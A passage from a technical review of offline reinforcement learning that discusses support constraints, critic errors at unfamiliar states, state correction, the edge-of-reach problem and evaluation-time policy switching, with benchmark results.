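| LASER | Inferred from the decoder | Inspected in a small navigation task |

SPOT beat CQL by 55.8 points in total on the three medium datasets and by 26.3 on medium-replay, but lost by 7.6 on medium-expert. This pattern is consistent with the expectation that a support constraint helps most when the good actions are not the most common ones.

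Gao and colleagues tested the penalty's shape more directly. They paired SPOT's penalty with OSC's diffusion model, so that the two methods differed only in how they penalised actions. OSC's penalty, which treats actions inside the support almost equally, gave better returns on all the locomotion datasets tested. Once the weight on OSC's penalty was large, raising it further made little difference on Walker2d medium, as one would expect if most actions had already passed the cutoff. A cutoff that was too strict or too loose lowered the return. These results support the idea that freedom inside the support is useful, although the evidence comes only from returns.

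### Changing the strength of one constraint

Algorithms differ in many ways besides their constraints, so it helps to vary the constraint within a single algorithm. The neighbourhood paper does this by changing a weight in ANQ. Increasing the weight reduces the permitted distance from logged actions. A very large weight restricts ANQ to the logged actions, and a weight of zero removes the constraint.

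As the permitted distance grew, the Q-values rose and in some runs diverged. Returns rose at moderate distances, which suggests that actions slightly beyond the logged ones were worth using. They fell at larger distances, which suggests that the critic's errors outweighed the benefit of those actions. The comparison doesn't include value gaps, so it can't show exactly where the values stopped being accurate.

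The paper proves that neighbourhoods around logged actions approximate the behaviour policy's support, but only if the log has enough actions at the same state. The number required is (2/ε)ᵈ, ignoring a constant and a logarithmic factor, where ε is the neighbourhood's radius and d is the number of action dimensions. With a radius of 0.1, Hopper's three joints require about 8,000 actions per state and HalfCheetah's six require about 64 million. Because continuous states rarely repeat, ANQ's success must depend on the network combining information from similar states, which the proof doesn't cover.

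In one further test, the researchers mixed random data with expert data, and in another they discarded part of the AntMaze data. ANQ generally did better than SPOT and IQL in both, and its lead grew as the share of expert data fell and as more transitions were removed. The researchers suggest that SPOT did worse because its density model fits the behaviour policy poorly in these conditions. If so, the first claim in the chain would not hold.

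Han and colleagues use one parameter to move between a support constraint, a KL constraint and imitation. For a fixed critic, their best policy satisfies

π(a|s) ∝ exp(Q(s, a) / α) · β(a|s)^(λ/α),

where α now sets how strongly the policy favours high Q-values. Suppose the log has a good action with a probability of 0.1 and a poor one with 0.9, and the good action's Q-value is higher by exactly α. At λ = 0 the behaviour policy's probabilities have no influence inside the support, and the agent picks the good action 73% of the time. At λ = α, which corresponds to a KL constraint, this falls to 23%. At λ = 2α it is 3%, and the agent imitates the log more strictly than the log's own probabilities would suggest.

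One experiment compared ACPO, which adjusts λ during training, with versions that fixed λ at 0, α and 100, using the same rules for training the critic. ACPO performed best overall on the six datasets tested. The version with λ fixed at 0 is the purest support constraint, so its lower returns are evidence against the idea that it is always best to let the agent choose freely within the support. If the critic's values are unreliable early in training, staying close to common actions can be useful even when rarer ones are inside the support.

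### False peaks inside the support

Zhang and colleagues, who introduced LASER, give an example in which keeping actions inside the support isn't enough. Agents must reach a target on a plane without getting stuck at a wall. Without a support constraint, they chose actions with unreliable Q-values and failed. When a constraint limited them to actions that a model of the logged data could generate, some still got stuck.

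The researchers plotted the critic's values at the state just before the agents hit the wall. The values had a false peak among the permitted actions, and the policy had narrowed to nearly identical actions at that peak. The agent was already choosing the actions its critic rated highest, so a better search for high values would not have helped.

Adding noise to the actions in the training targets removed the false peak, but the policy remained narrow and performed poorly. Rewarding the policy for keeping a wider spread of actions improved the critic and the policy, and the agent reached the target. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a wider spread lets training evaluate more of the permitted actions. This result comes from one small task, but it contradicts the assumption that values are accurate wherever the data provide support.

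LASER had the best overall results among the flow-based methods tested on 40 tasks from OGBench, a newer benchmark. It used the same settings for every task, while some of its rivals had settings tuned for each one. Because LASER combines a support constraint with the reward for spread, its scores can't be credited to the constraint alone. Methods with an explicit reward for spread also did better in a comparison across 20 harder manipulation tasks.

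NeoRL2, a 2025 benchmark, has tasks based on industrial control, nuclear fusion and healthcare, with delays, outside disturbances and limited data. Over its seven datasets, ACPO scored 512.2 with three seeds, while TD3+BC scored 448.6 and plain imitation 435.0. The logged behaviour scored 426.2, and five of the eight methods did worse, including CQL at 396.7 and EDAC at 371.2. ACPO was best on four datasets but scored below the logged behaviour on SafetyHalfCheetah (67.1 against 73.6). When data are this limited, staying near them beats many more ambitious methods.

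### Agents that do better with more freedom

Some of the clearest evidence that a constraint can be too tight comes from RIQL, a version of IQL by Fu, Wu and Boulet whose actor imitates the data less closely. RIQL's total score over nine D4RL datasets was 759.05 and IQL's was 690.04, an average gain of about 7.7 points per dataset.

IQL's critic doesn't depend on its actor, so the new actor could move further from the data without feeding overestimated actions back into the critic. This may be why relaxing the constraint was safe, and it's consistent with Choi and colleagues' finding that a chain of actors can keep its training targets close to the data while the deployed actor moves further away. The result doesn't show that the new actions were outside the support, because the old actor may have stayed too close to common actions when the log contained better ones.

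EDAC has no explicit constraint on its policy, and its actions range more widely than CQL's. On the three medium locomotion datasets, An and colleagues report scores for EDAC that total 260.0, compared with 255.4 for OSC and 245.6 for ANQ, so an agent can earn a high return on these datasets without a support constraint. EDAC's poor results on NeoRL2 and the new AntMaze datasets suggest that its form of pessimism is less reliable elsewhere.

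*Beyond Penalization* sorts out-of-support actions into beneficial and harmful ones. Its diffusion reconstruction error can help indicate how unusual an action is, but it contains no information about reward, so identifying the beneficial actions requires another criterion. If that criterion is only a high Q-value, the argument is circular. In the worked example, the critic values the unlogged action at 15 although its true value is 2, so sorting by Q-value would classify it as beneficial.

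A higher overall score for the agent would be encouraging but wouldn't validate the labels, because an agent can gain from some labelled actions and lose from others. A stronger test would restore simulator states and compare the results of taking actions from each group with the result of taking the best logged action. If the actions labelled beneficial did not beat the logged action, the labels would be wrong.

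### Fewer unsupported actions, stable training or good imitation

A constraint can raise returns by keeping the agent away from unsupported actions, but it can also do so by stabilising the critic or making the agent copy good behaviour. D4RL provides evidence for all three.

Imitation explains much of the medium-expert results. Singh and colleagues report that a method that copies only the 10% of logged trajectories with the highest returns scored a total of 312.8 on the three medium-expert datasets. SPOT scored 298.2 on the same datasets. High scores there are poor evidence that a method avoids overestimated actions, because an agent can do as well without a critic. On medium-replay, the imitator scored only 179.0 and SPOT scored 244.0, so copying the best trajectories can't explain SPOT's success there.

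The best evidence about stable training comes from changing SPOT's base algorithm. Wu and colleagues kept the density penalty but replaced TD3 with SAC. The AntMaze total fell from 359.6 to 197.2 with SAC, and to 154.8 with SAC without the entropy bonus. The locomotion total fell much less, from 773.0 to 695.0 with SAC and 722.8 without the entropy bonus.

Wu and colleagues attribute the AntMaze failures to extrapolation error and credit two features of TD3 with reducing it. TD3 adds noise to the actions in its training targets, which makes the critic less sensitive to narrow false peaks. Its actor also outputs a single action instead of a random sample, which may be less likely to land outside the data. The second feature concerns unsupported actions, so the experiment doesn't completely separate the explanations, but it does show that the same penalty can succeed or fail depending on how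 the rest of the agent trains. The LayerNorm result also shows that the rest of the agent matters, since LayerNorm kept TD3's Q-values stable without any constraint on its actions.

The evidence that avoiding unsupported actions helps in its own right comes mainly from BEAR's random-data result and from experiments that vary a constraint within one algorithm. SPOT failed on Walker2d medium when its constraint was weakest, and ANQ's values diverged in some runs when its neighbourhoods were too large. But loosening a constraint also makes training less stable, so these experiments don't separate the effect of avoiding unsupported actions from the effect of stability. Researchers could separate the two by training agents with and without a support constraint, each with and without LayerNorm, and measuring the share of unsupported actions, the value gap and the return in all four cases. If the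 constraint reduced the gap and raised the return even among agents with stable critics, stability alone could not explain its success.

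## When the agent reaches states the data do not cover

An agent can choose well-supported actions at every logged state and still fail when it runs, because its actions gradually take it to states that are not in the log. The behaviour policy took no actions in those states, so researchers cannot tell from the log which actions are in its support. The actor and critic were not trained on those states either, so their outputs there depend on how the networks generalise.

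### How supported actions lead out of the data

Suppose a behaviour policy moves a robot left or right along a corridor with equal probability, by an average of 1 cm per step with a standard deviation of 0.1 cm. The trained agent always moves 1.1 cm to the right. This is only one standard deviation from the average logged move to the right, so the agent's actions pass likelihood and distance tests at logged states. But because the behaviour policy's moves mostly cancel out, the agent's steady movement to the right can take it to positions the data do not cover.

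| Steps taken | Agent's distance from the centre line | Expected number of 1,000 logged episodes that also moved right every time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 cm | 500 |
| 5 | 5.5 cm | 31 |
| 10 | 11 cm | 1 |
| 15 | 16.5 cm | 0.03 |

By step 15, the agent is probably several centimetres from the nearest logged episodes. If the actor then steers it into the wall, no test at logged states could have predicted that.

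Mao and colleagues list three other ways to reach an unfamiliar state. The agent may take an unreliable out-of-support action, the environment may behave randomly, or something external such as wind or a person may push the agent. The agent hasn't been trained to act in such a state, so its actions can take it even further from the data.

### Separating the critic, the policy and the states it visits

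In *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2024) asked which of three problems holds offline agents back: an inaccurate value function, a policy that makes poor use of it, or a policy that generalises poorly to the states it visits when it runs.

They separated the first two by using algorithms that train the critic without the policy and then extract a policy from the finished critic, so they could vary the amount of data for each stage independently. A stage is a bottleneck if giving it more data raises the return. They combined two ways of training the critic with three ways of extracting a policy in each of eight environments, for 15,488 runs in total.

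Two of the three extraction methods were AWR, which uses weighted imitation, and DDPG+BC, which follows the critic's gradient and adds a penalty for leaving the logged actions. DDPG+BC matched or beat AWR in 15 of 16 settings. On a walking task with data from exploratory policies, AWR scored 99 and DDPG+BC scored 191 with the same IQL critic. Replacing that critic with one that only estimates the behaviour policy's values changed these scores by 5 points or less. The large AntMaze task was an exception, where the IQL critic gave scores of 12 to 24, depending on the extraction method, and the simpler critic gave 0 with all three.

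For the third factor, Park and colleagues measured how far a policy's actions are from those of an expert π*:

error = E[‖π(s) − π*(s)‖²].

Park and colleagues computed this error over training states, over states held back from the same log, and over states the agent visited when it ran. They trained IQL agents offline on six D4RL tasks, let them continue learning online, and tracked all three errors over eight seeds. In many of the tasks, the error at visited states fell while the other two stayed flat. The error at visited states was also the best predictor of the return. They concluded that offline agents may already act about as well as they can at states like those in the log, and that generalisation to other states is often the main barrier to better performance.

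The evidence is suggestive, but the error at visited states can fall for more than one reason. Suppose an agent's error is 0.1 at familiar states and 1.0 at unfamiliar ones. If the share of its time spent at unfamiliar states drops from a half to a tenth, its average error falls from 0.55 to 0.19, even if its actions at those states are no better. The agents also used AWR, which favours logged actions and might therefore have kept the errors at logged states flat. Park and colleagues acknowledge that distance from an expert can be a misleading measure when several different actions are equally good.

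A smaller experiment in the same paper is more convincing. The researchers trained two policies to imitate logged behaviour in a maze, without a critic. One received the robot's coordinates directly, and the other received them after a smooth, reversible transformation. The policies had nearly identical errors at training and held-back states, but their success rates and their errors at the states they visited when run were very different. A good agent and a much worse one would therefore have had nearly the same score if the researchers had measured only distance from the expert's actions at logged states.

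Park and colleagues suggest collecting data that cover more states, even if the actions are worse. When they added more noise to an expert's actions during data collection, the trained agents generally performed better. They also tried adjusting each action at run time to raise its value under the frozen critic:

a ← a + β∇ₐQ(s, a),

where β is here a step size rather than the behaviour policy. This improved IQL on many of eight tasks, so the critic must have contained useful information at the states the agents visited. But the step size ranged from 0.0003 to 1 across environments, and a method that relies on the critic so directly could do harm if its values are wrong.

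### What later work supports and disputes

Results from Lin and colleagues support the claim about policy extraction. When they replaced IQL's actor with their imitator, whose proposals the critic ranks, average success over 30 tasks rose from 47.9% to 68.5%. IQL's original actor had evidently been making poor use of its critic. The comparison doesn't show how much unfamiliar states reduced either agent's success.

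*Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (2025) gives value learning a larger role. On difficult tasks with long horizons, many standard offline algorithms improved little even with datasets of about a billion transitions. Controlled experiments linked poor performance to errors that build up in the critic's targets over many steps. The paper also finds that long horizons make the policy harder to learn, so it only qualifies the 2024 conclusion. The large AntMaze exception fits this account, since the critic there has to propagate a rare reward back over a long path.

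The critic can also generalise wrongly between states. Kang, Kim and Oh (2026), in *Latent Representation Alignment for Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, plotted value functions for agents that must reach a goal in a maze. A standard network gave high values to places that were close to the goal in a straight line but separated from it by a wall. A network designed to represent travel distances reduced this error, even with the same training objective. A standard network trained with the other method's objective failed to learn usable values. The network's structure therefore mattered more here than the objective.

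Kang and colleagues call this kind of error a fundamental bottleneck. Park and colleagues agree with them that generalisation between states matters, but the two groups find the failure in different networks. Not every failure of generalisation involves unfamiliar states, since a leaking value function can also cause an agent to choose badly at states that the data cover well.

### Training an agent to return to the data

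Mao and colleagues' algorithm, SCAS, tries to prevent both problems with a single penalty. It takes a logged transition from s to s′, adds a little noise to s to get a nearby state ŝ, and uses a learned dynamics model M to predict where the agent's action would lead from there. The penalty is

E[exp(α(V(s′) − V(s))) · ‖M(ŝ, π(ŝ)) − s′‖²],

where V is the estimated value of a state. The squared distance teaches the agent to get from ŝ back to a logged state. The exponential gives more weight to transitions that lead to better states. With α at 5, a rise in value of 0.2 multiplies the weight by 2.7, and a fall of 0.2 multiplies it by 0.37.

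When the noise is zero, the same penalty discourages out-of-support actions because the agent's action has to lead to a state that a logged action led to. For a small environment with countable states, the paper proves that the best policy under the penalty stays within the behaviour policy's support.

Mao and colleagues collected 50,000 states visited by each of three agents, SCAS, CQL and TD3+BC, on HalfCheetah medium-expert and plotted them in two dimensions beside 50,000 logged states. Almost all of SCAS's states fell within the logged region, while CQL and TD3+BC also visited states outside it. A critic from a fully trained online agent gave the states outside the region very low values.

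The paper doesn't report what share of the states were outside the data, and the scores suggest that reaching such states sometimes hurt performance only slightly. TD3+BC scored 90.7 on this dataset and SCAS scored 91.7, although the TD3+BC score comes from an earlier paper and the agent in the plot may have done worse. CQL scored 75.6.

A maze experiment tests state correction more directly. The researchers deleted every transition that included a state in one quarter of an open maze, then started the trained agents there. SCAS left the missing region in an average of 22.8 steps and IQL in 37.7. SCAS also scored higher, at 571.9 against 335.0. The noise in SCAS's training had a standard deviation of 0.003, which is too small to cover a region that size, so the networks must have generalised the correction much further than the noise reached.

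Mao and colleagues also compared SCAS's Q-values with its actual returns over 1,000 episodes and found that they stayed close. Without the penalty, the Q-values diverged. Q-values also diverged in two earlier state-correction methods when the researchers removed the CQL penalty those methods normally use. Teaching an agent to return to familiar states is therefore not always enough to keep its Q-values accurate.

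Changing one setting at a time shows what the parts of SCAS contributed:

| Change | Effect on returns |
|---|---|
| Remove the whole penalty | Poor performance, with overestimated values |
| Ignore the value of the next state (α = 0) | Much worse on the AntMaze tasks |
| Add no noise to the states | Somewhat worse on the AntMaze tasks |
| Add very large noise (standard deviation 1) | Much worse on the AntMaze tasks |
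| Train the actor on the penalty alone | Still good on most tasks |

The version of SCAS without noise still keeps the agent from leaving familiar states but doesn't teach it to get back to them, so its lower scores are evidence that learning to get back helps. The value weighting seems to have mattered more. It makes the agent prefer good outcomes as well as familiar ones, so SCAS's high scores can't be credited to state correction alone.

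Adding the penalty to other algorithms also improved their scores. CQL's total score over nine locomotion datasets rose from 678.4 to 755.5, though more than half of that gain came from the Hopper medium dataset. IQL's total rose by 37.9 and TD3+BC's by 15.8.

### The edge-of-reach problem

Unfamiliar states can also corrupt training. Model-based algorithms such as MOPO let the agent practise in a learned simulator so that it can try unlogged actions. The simulator's errors build up over the course of a run, so these algorithms keep runs short and start them from logged states.

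Suppose the logged positions lie between 0 and 2, the agent can move up to 1 per step, and each practice run lasts three steps. The agent can reach any position up to 4 within two steps and then try an action there. It can reach positions between 4 and 5 only on the third step, when the run ends. Those positions appear in training as next states, so their values enter the targets, but the agent never acts from them, so nothing corrects their values. If one is too high, the error spreads backwards, as it did from the unlogged action in the earlier example.

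Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, define an edge-of-reach state as one that some policy can reach at the last step of a practice run but no policy can reach earlier. They tested how much these states matter by replacing the learned simulator with the true one. The agents did not improve, which suggests that errors in the simulator were not the main problem.

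| Dataset | MOBILE, learned simulator | MOBILE, true simulator | RAVL, true simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah medium | 74.6 | 72.2 | 76.4 |
| HalfCheetah medium-replay | 71.7 | 72.2 | 77.3 |
| HalfCheetah medium-expert | 108.2 | 84.9 | 109.3 |
| Hopper medium | 106.6 | 17.2 | 101.6 |
| Hopper medium-replay | 103.9 | 71.5 | 101.1 |
| Hopper medium-expert | 112.6 | 6.1 | 107.2 |
| Walker2d medium | 87.7 | 7.2 | 101.2 |
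| Walker2d medium-replay | 89.9 | 7.9 | 86.4 |
| Walker2d medium-expert | 115.2 | 7.7 | 103.5 |

MOBILE, MOPO and similar methods penalise uncertainty about the simulator's predictions. With a perfect simulator that penalty is zero, so they all reduce to the same unpenalised algorithm and fail in the same way. Sims and colleagues argue that these penalties had been working partly by accident, because uncertainty tends to be high far from the data, where edge-of-reach states also tend to lie.

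A toy task gives the best evidence for the mechanism. An agent moved around a plane with perfect dynamics, but its practice runs lasted 10 steps instead of the full 30. Its Q-values exploded, and it ignored the rewards and headed for an arbitrary edge-of-reach state. When the researchers supplied correct values for only the edge-of-reach states, about 0.4% of the states in training, the agent learned the task. The evidence on D4RL is less direct. MOBILE's scores on HalfCheetah medium and medium-replay barely changed when it used the true simulator, so short practice runs don't always cause a collapse.

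RAVL, the method Sims and colleagues propose, takes the lowest estimate from an ensemble of critics, as EDAC does. In the toy task, the critics' estimates differed much more at edge-of-reach states than at others. RAVL trains its critics on actions its agent chooses, so their estimates differ mainly when a state is unfamiliar. In EDAC, the critics train on logged actions but then have to evaluate the agent's own actions, so unfamiliar actions are the main source of differences. Researchers therefore need to know what data the critics were trained on before interpreting differences between their estimates.

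### Measuring along the agent's own path

Likelihood, distance and value gaps can all be measured at visited states instead of logged ones. In an environment where running the agent is safe, a researcher can do this as follows:

1. Run the agent for many episodes and save every state, action and reward.
2. For each visited state, compute the distance to the nearest logged states, with each state variable scaled to a similar range.
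3. Compute the same distances for some held-back logged episodes, and use them to set a cutoff for unfamiliar states. Whole episodes are necessary because neighbouring steps of one episode are nearly identical and would make the cutoff too strict.
4. Compute the behaviour likelihood of each action, and its distance from actions logged in nearby states.
5. Compare the critic's value at each step with the discounted rewards the agent collects from that step on.
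6. Plot the results against the number of steps since the start, separately for familiar and unfamiliar states.

The likelihoods become unreliable once the agent leaves the data, because the fitted model of β is extrapolating too. In the corridor, every logged move was about 1 cm, so the model would probably give a 1.1 cm move a high density even at 16.5 cm from the centre line. The action would look well supported even though the log has no actions there.

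A model of states and actions together would detect that something was unusual but not what. Its log-density is the sum of two parts:

log p(s, a) = log p(s) + log β(a|s).

A log-likelihood of −12 for a state-action pair could come from −10 for the state and −2 for the action given that state, or the reverse. Disagreement among dynamics models or critics also combines the effects of an unfamiliar state and an unfamiliar action. Computing the disagreement for several actions in the same visited state helps separate them. If it's 9 for the agent's action and 2 for an imitation policy's action, the agent's action is probably the cause. If it's 9 and 8.5, the state is a more likely cause, although the imitation policy may also choose strange actions in a state missing from its training data.

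A researcher can also find the first unfamiliar state in each episode and examine the actions just before it. A very unlikely action immediately before that state suggests that the action took the agent outside the data, while a long run of ordinary actions suggests that the agent drifted there, as in the corridor.

Value gaps are even harder to trace to a cause. Suppose a robot earns a reward of 3 per step and the critic predicts a return of 300 at the start, which is correct at a discount of 0.99 if the robot keeps walking. If the robot drifts into an unfamiliar posture and falls at step 50, its discounted return is only about 118. The gap at the start is then about +182, even though the first state and action were both familiar and the fall that explains the gap happened 50 steps later.

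### Using critic disagreement while the agent acts

If critic disagreement identifies risky situations, an agent should be able to use it to avoid them. Neggatu, Houssineau and Montana (2025), in *Evaluation-Time Policy Switching for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, tested this by training two policies separately on the same data. One imitates the log. The other, TD3-N, is a version of TD3 with ten critics and no constraint on its actions. At each step, the agent takes TD3-N's action only if

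Q_med(s, a_RL) − f · σ(s, a_RL) ≥ Q_med(s, a_BC).

Here a_RL is TD3-N's action, a_BC is the imitator's action, Q_med is the median of the critics' estimates and σ is their standard deviation. The weight f is larger when the logged episodes have similar returns, which the researchers take as a sign of narrow data. If the median is 105 for TD3-N's action and 100 for the imitator's, and σ is 4, then an f of 1 gives TD3-N's action a penalised value of 105 − 4 = 101. This is above 100, so the agent takes that action. If f is 2, the penalised value is 105 − 8 = 97, so the agent takes the imitator's action.

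| Dataset | Imitation | TD3-N | Switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper medium-replay | 26.6 | 99.3 | 99.7 |
| HalfCheetah medium | 41.9 | 65.0 | 62.9 |
| HalfCheetah expert | 92.6 | 75.5 | 94.7 |
| Walker2d expert | 108.2 | 26.7 | 105.4 |
| Hopper expert | 110.6 | 5.3 | 37.8 |
| AntMaze medium-play | 0 | 8.3 | 63.3 |
| AntMaze medium-diverse | 0 | 2.7 | 71.0 |
| AntMaze large-play | 0 | 0 | 41.0 |
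| AntMaze large-diverse | 0 | 0 | 49.7 |

In AntMaze, switching between two policies that almost always failed produced one that often succeeded, which merely copying the better policy can't explain. On the expert datasets for HalfCheetah and Walker2d, switching recovered nearly all of the performance TD3-N had lost, or slightly more than all of it.

Neggatu and colleagues found that on Hopper expert, a very narrow dataset, the critics became overconfident outside the data, so the agent kept following TD3-N when it should have imitated the dataset's actions. The warning signal was weakest on the kind of data where unconstrained agents most need it. They also note that longer episodes give the agent more chances to choose an action that leads out of the data, and give this as one reason a rival method did better on the larger mazes. That method also had settings tuned for each maze.

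The rule compares values as well as disagreement, and Neggatu and colleagues did not test it with f set to zero, which would remove the penalty for disagreement and show more directly how much disagreement adds to the median values. They did try a fixed f that ignored how varied the data were, and the Walker2d expert score fell from 105.4 to 80.9. This suggests that the size of the penalty matters.

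Switching also can't guarantee that the agent will return from an unfamiliar state to familiar ones. The penalty applies only to TD3-N's action, so strong disagreement makes the agent more likely to imitate. But the imitator wasn't trained on that state either. The rule is probably most useful just before the agent leaves the states covered by the data, while the imitator still has logged examples to follow.
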